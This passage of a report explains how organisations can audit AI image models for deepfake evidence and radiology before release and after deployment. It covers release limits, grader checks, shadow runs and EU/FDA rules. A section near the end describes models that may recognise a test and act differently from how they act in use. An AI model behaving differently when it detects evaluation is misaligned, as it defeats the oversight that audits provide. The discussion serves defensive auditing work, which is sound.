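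A lawyer who has received a verdict of "authentic" needs to know whether confidence in that verdict is higher for authentic photographs than for fakes. The published figures make it possible to work this out. Tan and colleagues combined verdict and confidence into one suspicion score and calculated its AUROC, the chance that a fake gets a higher score than an authentic photograph. Because the models called every authentic photograph real, removing the fakes they caught gives the AUROC among photographs they called real:

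AUROC among "real" verdicts = (AUROC − sensitivity) / (1 − sensitivity)

| Model | AUROC, all images | Sensitivity | AUROC among "real" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

GPT-5.1's confidence is slightly informative, while the two Gemini models score close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Qwen3-VL tended to be more confident about the fakes it accepted than about the authentic photographs. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect fakes better than their verdicts suggest, but by this calculation, using the models' stated confidence recovers little of that ability.

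### Portraits

Models do far better on portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 66 real photographs and 132 portraits of the same people generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. They compared the models with 1,667 adults who had judged portraits from the same collection. Like the adults, each model first saw four labelled examples.

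Adults in their twenties scored 88.5% and those in their sixties scored 65.9%, with real and AI images weighted equally. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat the young adults. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of five newer models tested in July, scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% in the main test and averaged 91.9% over five repeats with other examples.

The table shows the two July leaders and the two models with the most extreme leanings. The d' values for the last two are calculated from the published rates.

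| Model | AI images caught | Real photographs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 98.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 77.3% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 31.8% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 98.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

People in their twenties had an average d' of 2.33, and people of all ages had a c near zero, meaning they had little bias towards either answer. Both July leaders are better than young adults at telling real portraits from fake ones, but Claude Fable 5 leans towards answering "fake" and GPT-5.6 Sol towards answering "real". If 10% of the portraits an organisation received were fakes like these, about two-thirds of those Claude flagged would be genuine, compared with roughly one in seven of those GPT-5.6 Sol flagged. Claude's "real" verdicts would be more reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Claude missed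 none of the 132 fakes.

A model that tends to call photographs fake is dangerous in court because it can help a party discredit genuine evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that warns judges about this tactic, known as the "liar's dividend". Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of the real photographs AI-generated, so a party disputing a genuine photograph could probably get the model to call it fake.

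The portrait scores don't transfer to photographs of damaged goods. Qwen3-VL-235B, which was tested in both studies, scored 87.1% on portraits, level with the best June models, but would score only 66% on an equal mix of the evidence photographs. The gap has several possible causes, since the portraits came from generators frozen in July 2025 and the models received labelled examples. Tan and colleagues tested none of the July models, which might do better on evidence photographs than the older ones.

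Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy in the July models. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, and for most June models, average confidence differed by less than 2 points between right and wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. This gap between right and wrong answers was 9.3 points for Claude Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

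The improvement is real, but the Brier scores overstate it because they also depend on accuracy. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best June model. It was right on 183 of 198 images, so it would also have scored 0.070 by stating 92% confidence every time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.073, somewhat better than the 0.083 it would have scored that way.

### Verdicts that change and reasons that don't help

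Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different labelled examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the images. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, changing its answer on 11.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 84.5% with one set of examples.

Changing the examples in the prompt explains only part of the instability in the models' answers. When the researchers reran four of the June models with an identical prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and GPT-5.5 changed 9.1%. When the examples were different, those figures rose to 6.8% and 11.4%. Most of GPT-5.5's instability therefore occurs even with an identical prompt, and a lawyer who dislikes a verdict might get another by asking again.

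A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. In the portrait study, models that cited over-smooth skin were 24 percentage points more accurate than average on AI images and 78 points less accurate on real photographs. Kim and colleagues conclude that such reasons track the verdict rather than whether the image is real. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because any reason given for answering "AI" will accompany right answers on AI images and wrong ones on real photographs.

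Comparing only answers with the same verdict is a fairer test, and in that comparison some reasons were informative. When a model answered "AI", it was right 12 percentage points more often if it cited over-smooth skin. But when it answered "real", one of its most common reasons, that the portrait looked natural or realistic, made no clear difference to its accuracy.

The models used similar stock phrases to justify their verdicts on the evidence photographs. GPT-5.1 supported 96% of its "real" verdicts with general remarks, such as that the textures looked natural or no AI artefacts were visible, while people did so for 14% of theirs. One fake showed burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with a confidence of 6 or 7, citing features such as lighting and texture. One participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

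### Testing a system before relying on it

An organisation that wants to use such verdicts could adapt the two studies in five steps:

1. Collect several hundred photographs of the kind it handles from people who can vouch for having taken them.
2. Make fakes of similar scenes with several generators, including the newest, and save all the files in the same size and format so that these can't give the answer away.
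3. Run the system with the prompt its users will have. Calculate specificity, and calculate sensitivity separately for each generator.
4. Repeat the run with an unchanged prompt and then with different examples, and count the verdicts that change.
5. Put the lowest sensitivity into the formula above with several plausible shares of fakes. If a verdict of "authentic" barely lowers the chance of a fake, the software shouldn't display that word. "No sign of fabrication found" is more accurate, and the error rate should appear beside it.

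Watermarks need a separate check. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) found in *Beyond Generation* that Gemini's detection accuracy was 10% lower on Gemini-made faces that carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, than on a control group without it. Evidently, a model can't be relied on to read a watermark just by looking at the picture. A missing watermark also proves little, because many generators don't add one and Tan and colleagues describe an easy way to remove it.

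### Rules of evidence in the United States

US federal courts apply different rules to a photograph and to a model's verdict on it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the photograph is what the party claims, and a witness's testimony usually suffices. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents three legal scholars' argument that the rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't. Participants in the evidence study often couldn't tell, but they were not judges or jurors and had no testimony or case file to help them.

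A model's verdict is closer to an expert's opinion. Rule 702 requires experts to show that their methods, including any AI tools they use, are reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover that case. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the original draft applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness.

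The proposal drew more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some critics thought it premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence and that "machine-generated", read literally, would cover a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered the objection about unreliable evidence by pointing out that the existing rules already let parties offer AI evidence without an expert (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

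In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the draft but decided against publishing it for further comment. The committee reported to its parent committee's June meeting that the rule would go back for study in the autumn. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system works, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

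Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether its output can be reproduced. By that standard, a system's high score on portraits would do little to support its verdict on a photograph of a dented car, and a verdict that changed when the lawyer asked again would be hard to defend.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for disputed photographs and recordings. A party who alleges that an item is an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee saw no urgent need for this rule, partly because only 15 judges in a federal survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues, a count that can't include fakes nobody challenged.

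*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The July portrait results don't refute this prediction, since those models were judging images from year-old generators. In September, the committee's reporter had proposed a list of facts that might support a challenge. The list relies mostly on evidence outside the picture, such as missing metadata, a missing original file or a gap in the record of who held it.

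Neither rule is in force. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) notes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A claims handler could presumably repeat a model's verdict on a photograph in the same way, and the opposing lawyer would then have to show the court how often such verdicts are wrong.

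## Deciding on release and monitoring the system in use

The tests give an organisation an error rate for each kind of self-report. To decide whether to release the system, the organisation needs a limit for each rate. It should set these limits before testing, because otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever rates the system achieves.

### Setting a limit for each self-report

The limit follows from the harm calculation used earlier to rank self-reports:

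tolerated rate = accepted false reports the organisation can bear per year / (occasions for a false report per year × share of false reports that operators accept)

Suppose 200 image uploads a year fail unnoticed at a hospital, and clinicians would accept every finding the model invented. If the hospital can tolerate at most two such findings a year, the model may invent a finding in at most 1% of these cases (2/200). If the hospital installs software that catches 190 of the failed uploads, the model receives 10 requests without an image, and the limit rises to 20% (2/10). Installing that check is probably easier than finding a model that meets the 1% limit.

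A test result applies only to the system the auditor tested. That system includes the model version, the prompt, the settings, the answer format, and the software that resizes images and reads the answers. In Vohra's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped inventing melanomas when "skin mole" in the prompt was changed to "skin lesion".

### How many cases to test

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% failure rate and 300 cases, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An auditor who finds no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

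If the system fails once or twice, it may still meet the limit, but the auditor needs more cases to show it:

| Failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The auditor has to choose a row before testing starts. An auditor who starts with 299 cases and adds more after each failure, until the results fit some row, has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad system. The test in the first row, which allows no failures in 299 cases, also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time, but would pass the test in the last row, which allows up to three failures, 46% of the time.

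The cases also have to be independent. An auditor who ran Vohra's "skin lesion" prompt 300 times might find no failures and still not know how the system handles the same prompt with "skin mole". The wording, patient descriptions and image types should vary across the 300 cases in roughly the proportions that occur in use.

### Splitting the results

Suppose a hospital tolerates errors in at most 5% of the answers a system gives with at least 90% confidence. An auditor grades 600 such answers from three scanners. The highest plausible error rate here is the upper 95% confidence limit.

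| Scanner | Answers marked | Wrong | Highest plausible rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 6 (1.5%) | 2.9% | Release |
| B | 150 | 5 (3.3%) | 6.9% | Mark more answers |
| C | 50 | 9 (18%) | 29% | Have a person read every scan |
| All three | 600 | 20 (3.3%) | 4.8% | Would pass |

The combined results would have passed, even though Scanner C accounted for a twelfth of the answers and nearly half of the errors. Scanner B has the same error rate as the combined results, 3.3%, but doesn't pass because 150 answers are too few to rule out a rate above 5%. If its rate stays the same, the auditor will need roughly 350 more answers from Scanner B.

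The hospital should make the same comparison for sites and patient groups, and it should list the groups in advance. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, at least one will look bad about 64% of the time. The auditor should therefore retest any such group on fresh cases before excluding it permanently, and have a person read the group's scans in the meantime.

### Checking the grader

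Auditors often use another AI model to mark answers, since marking thousands by hand is slow. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 multimodal models as graders. Each grader saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether to accept that answer without seeing the correct one. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with each answer.

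Without explanations, the graders rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect than plain ones. On the medical questions, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 9.4 points, from 36.5%, when a plain justification was added. With a plausible explanation, graders accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" on their own.

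Overall grading accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the graders also became less likely to reject right answers. In signal detection terms, their bias shifted towards accepting answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

This shift can make a system appear to improve when none of its answers have changed. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the grader has the study's average rates:

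| Answers submitted with | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85 of 200 | 186 of 800 | 27% |
| A plain justification | 59 of 200 | 101 of 800 | 16% |

The 16% looks reasonably close to the true 20%, but 101 of the 160 answers the grader rejected were right, and it missed 141 real errors. An auditor who knows how often the grader rejects right and wrong answers can correct the total:

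true error rate = (reported rate − share of right answers rejected) / (share of wrong answers rejected − share of right answers rejected)

For the second row, this gives (16.0 − 12.6) / (29.7 − 12.6), or 20%. The correction doesn't show which answers are wrong, and it becomes unreliable when the two rejection rates are close.

To measure those rates, the auditor should have an expert mark a few hundred answers, including many wrong ones, and compare the grader's marks with the expert's. The auditor can't assume that a given grader behaves like the average. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them. An instruction to judge conservatively also had uneven effects, raising one model's rejection rate for persuasively argued wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowering another's by 1 point.

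In most of the audit's tests, the auditor can avoid much of the problem by removing the explanation and giving the grader the correct answer. That isn't possible in tests of stated reasons, because the explanation is being marked, so people should mark more of those cases. The auditor should check the grader even on simple answers, since the one Byun and colleagues used was stricter than a human expert.

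### Accurate systems with dangerous errors

A correctly marked test can still mislead if it counts every error equally. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist label each wrong option in 200 multiple-choice radiology questions by how much harm it could do (*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*). An error was high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers then tested 34 language models on the questions with different kinds of supporting text. The questions contained no images, and they leave open whether the results hold for image-based radiology.

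| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's note supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same note with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

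"Dangerous overconfidence" is the share of questions on which a model gave a harmful wrong answer and mostly repeated it when asked again. It measures agreement among the model's repeated answers, not its stated confidence.

A hospital that chose between the two search methods by accuracy would pick the multi-step search, which was 2.1 points more accurate. But that method also produced more dangerous overconfidence, 8.0% compared with 5.7%. The difference in high-risk errors is about one or two questions per model, which is too small to be given much weight.

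Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not track accuracy, but that conclusion is too strong for these averages. The two conditions with the highest accuracy also had by far the fewest high-risk errors. Accuracy seems to indicate large differences in safety fairly well but small ones poorly, and an organisation choosing between two good systems usually faces a small difference.

The results also support testing the whole system instead of relying on the model's reputation. The supporting text accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family accounted for 8%. Part of the 45% comes from notes written by clinicians who already knew the right answer, which no hospital could supply in practice.

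The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. When the models received no supporting text, between 53% and 97% of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions therefore produced at least a third of all high-risk errors. A hospital that finds such a cluster can send those kinds of cases to a person, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Release, restrict, hide or refuse

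With limits, marked results and a list of dangerous errors, the organisation has four options.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every rate is below its limit in every group | Release the system |
| The system passes for some tasks, scanners or patients but not others | Restrict it to those where it passed |
| The answers are good enough, but a self-report fails | Release the system and hide the self-report |
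| The answers are too often dangerous, or a failed self-report can't be hidden or made safe | Refuse the system |

It is often best to hide a model's stated confidence and stated reasons from users. A radiologist loses little if the software hides a "95%" that appears beside right and wrong readings alike. The software should remove the figure from the display and leave the prompt unchanged, because a new prompt may change the answers and would require new tests.

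Some self-reports can't be hidden without removing the finding itself, because any finding implies that the model received a scan. If a model fails the image-removal test, the organisation has to either reject the model or block its findings whenever the image is missing or unusable. After any such change, the auditor should test the system again in its final form.

### The shadow run

In a shadow run, also called a silent trial, the system processes live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. It can reveal faults that a prepared test set misses, such as an image format that the software handles badly. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this stage has received less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation.

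Skipping the shadow run can be a serious mistake. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a study by Kwong and colleagues in which a model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first shadow run. After the researchers fixed the problems, its AUROC was 0.85 and 0.91 on two further shadow-run datasets.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shadow run was used to choose which of the 124 findings an AI system looked for on chest X-rays should move a patient up the reporting queue. At seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester, the system silently processed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024. Few of these patients would have lung cancer, so the researchers also ran it on earlier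 X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer.

| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Known cancers missed | Ordinary X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 118 | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 53 | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 35 | 37.9% |

The clinicians chose the middle setting. If 1% of the ordinary patients had a detectable cancer, moving from 18 findings to 32 would flag about 1,500 more X-rays and catch about 7 more cancers. Moving from 32 to 41 would flag another 2,250 X-rays and catch about 2 more cancers.

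The results probably overstate the system's performance. The clinicians chose the 32 findings after seeing how common each was in the same two groups of patients. The study also left out cancers that the original radiologist hadn't reported as an abnormality, so it can't show how well the system detects cancers that people miss. The researchers' listed affiliations include the system's supplier as well as the trusts. The finding that 99.95% of unflagged patients had no cancer is less impressive than it sounds, because with a 1% cancer rate, a system that flagged nobody would score 99%.

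That system reported findings from a fixed list. For a VLM, the shadow run should also record the model's stated confidence, its stated reasons and whether it received the image. The auditor can then compare these records with the radiologist's report, which the model can't have influenced. After release, the radiologist may have followed the model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is right.

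A shadow run can't show how operators will respond to the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can't directly establish effects on workload or reporting time either. The next step is therefore a small trial in which operators see the output. At one institution described in *State of the AI*, volunteer radiologists use a new system in their ordinary work before its full release.

### Checks after release

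Before release, the organisation should write down what would make it withdraw the system. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* recommends such exit criteria for drift, bias and calibration failure. The organisation can use three regular checks, and a new audit after each update, to find out whether the system has met these criteria.

The organisation can add a few blank or mismatched images to the model's daily work as a test, as some airports insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of bags to test screeners. If a hospital inserts 10 blank images a week and the model starts inventing findings for 5% of them, the hospital has an 87% chance of catching at least one invented finding within four weeks.

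Such tests need safeguards. Each image should belong to an invented patient whose number can't match a real one, and the software should intercept the result before it reaches a medical record or a clinician. The tests must not delay real cases, and staff should know that the hospital runs them. A carmaker should never feed a false image to a moving car, but it can run a copy of the system on recorded drives.

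Errors the model makes confidently may escape close review because the system doesn't refer those cases to a person. Each month, a reader who hasn't seen the model's output should assess a random sample of the cases the system kept, to check the model's answers.

Suppose the organisation tolerates a 2% error rate, checks 100 answers a month and raises an alarm at six or more errors. If the true rate is 2%, a false alarm occurs in about 1.5% of months. If the rate rises to 8%, the alarm goes off in 82% of months. But if the rate rises only to 4%, most months will pass without an alarm, so the auditor should also add up the results over longer periods.

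**Drift.** Inputs may change, for example through darker images, a new scanner or more missing files, before anyone has marked enough answers to detect a higher error rate. The software should also track the share of each verdict and the share of cases handed over. Tracking average confidence alone isn't enough, as Ferdous's dark photographs showed.

Operators' behaviour can drift too. If radiologists open fewer original images or override the system less often each month, they may be relying on it more than expected when it was approved for release. In a car, software can also continuously compare the system's stated reasons with its planned motion.

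All of this requires a log of the input, output and model version for every case. Some hospitals already have much of what they need. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a multimodal model that drafts reports in daily use. Its server logs all activity to a monitoring database.

After every model update, the organisation should repeat the audit before operators see the new version's output. It can keep part of the old test set to compare the two versions on the same questions, but it should add new cases because the supplier may have trained on the old ones. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and let the organisation stay on the old version until the new audit is complete. A new prompt or image-processing step can also change the results, so the organisation should rerun any tests that the change could affect.

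### Models that recognise a test

All of these decisions depend on the system behaving the same way in testing and in use, but a model that detects a test may behave differently. This wouldn't require deception, since models can respond to small cues about their situation, as GPT-5.1 apparently did when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing.

A test set contains many cues that the system is being tested. Its questions may be unusually tidy, its patients may have no medical history, and blank images may appear far more often than in a clinic. The auditor can check whether these cues affect the system by running the same real cases twice, once in their ordinary form and once laid out like a benchmark. If the error rates differ, the auditor should rely on the results from the ordinary form and remove the cues from the other tests.

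The shadow run and the inserted images help because they reach the model through the same software as real cases, but a model might still recognise a blank image as a test. A low failure rate on blank images is therefore weaker evidence than a low failure rate when real uploads fail, and the organisation should review every failed upload. The auditor should also read the developer's system card, the safety report published with a model, for any sign that the model recognises tests or acts differently when it does.

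### What EU and US regulators require

The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirements, but those for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the dates as changed by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In the 2024 text, these include police use of AI to evaluate the reliability of evidence.
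- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In the 2024 text, these include many medical devices.

Under the 2024 text, the provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The errors made by physicians trained in AI suggest that awareness alone is weak protection against that bias. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law.

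*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time. Organisations still lack much of the technical detail they need to comply. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the promised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

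In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its most detailed advice is still a draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), and would not be binding even in final form. It recommends that makers:

- set the criteria for success before the study and explain any difference between the tested and released versions
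- state performance with margins of error, and break it down by patient group, site and equipment
- describe known limitations and explain what the output means
- test clinicians working with the device where it supports their decisions, as well as the device alone
- plan how to detect changes in performance, including those caused by missing data or changes in users' behaviour

The draft recommends that makers explain on the label the effect of lost inputs where the loss "may prevent" the device from producing an output. This advice suits older AI devices better than VLMs, which may produce a finding even when an input is missing. A VLM's maker should therefore also report the results of an image-removal test. The draft also recommends explaining any additional metrics shown with the output. That would presumably cover a confidence figure, but a maker could explain the figure without showing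 that it is lower for wrong answers.

The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that go through its 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It can make monitoring a condition of approval for devices that need full premarket approval.

The FDA plans to finalise the draft in the 2027 fiscal year and to draft separate advice on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October (FDA, 2026). *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the FDA, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance.

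According to the law firm Katten, the paper suggests basing the level of scrutiny on a device's clinical importance and autonomy, and assessing its competence on the model of physician training. It also raises the possibility of monitoring both the general-purpose model inside a device and the maker's own version. Monitoring both would help hospitals that buy a device built on another company's model, because an update to that model could change the device's self-reports even if the device maker's own software stayed the same.
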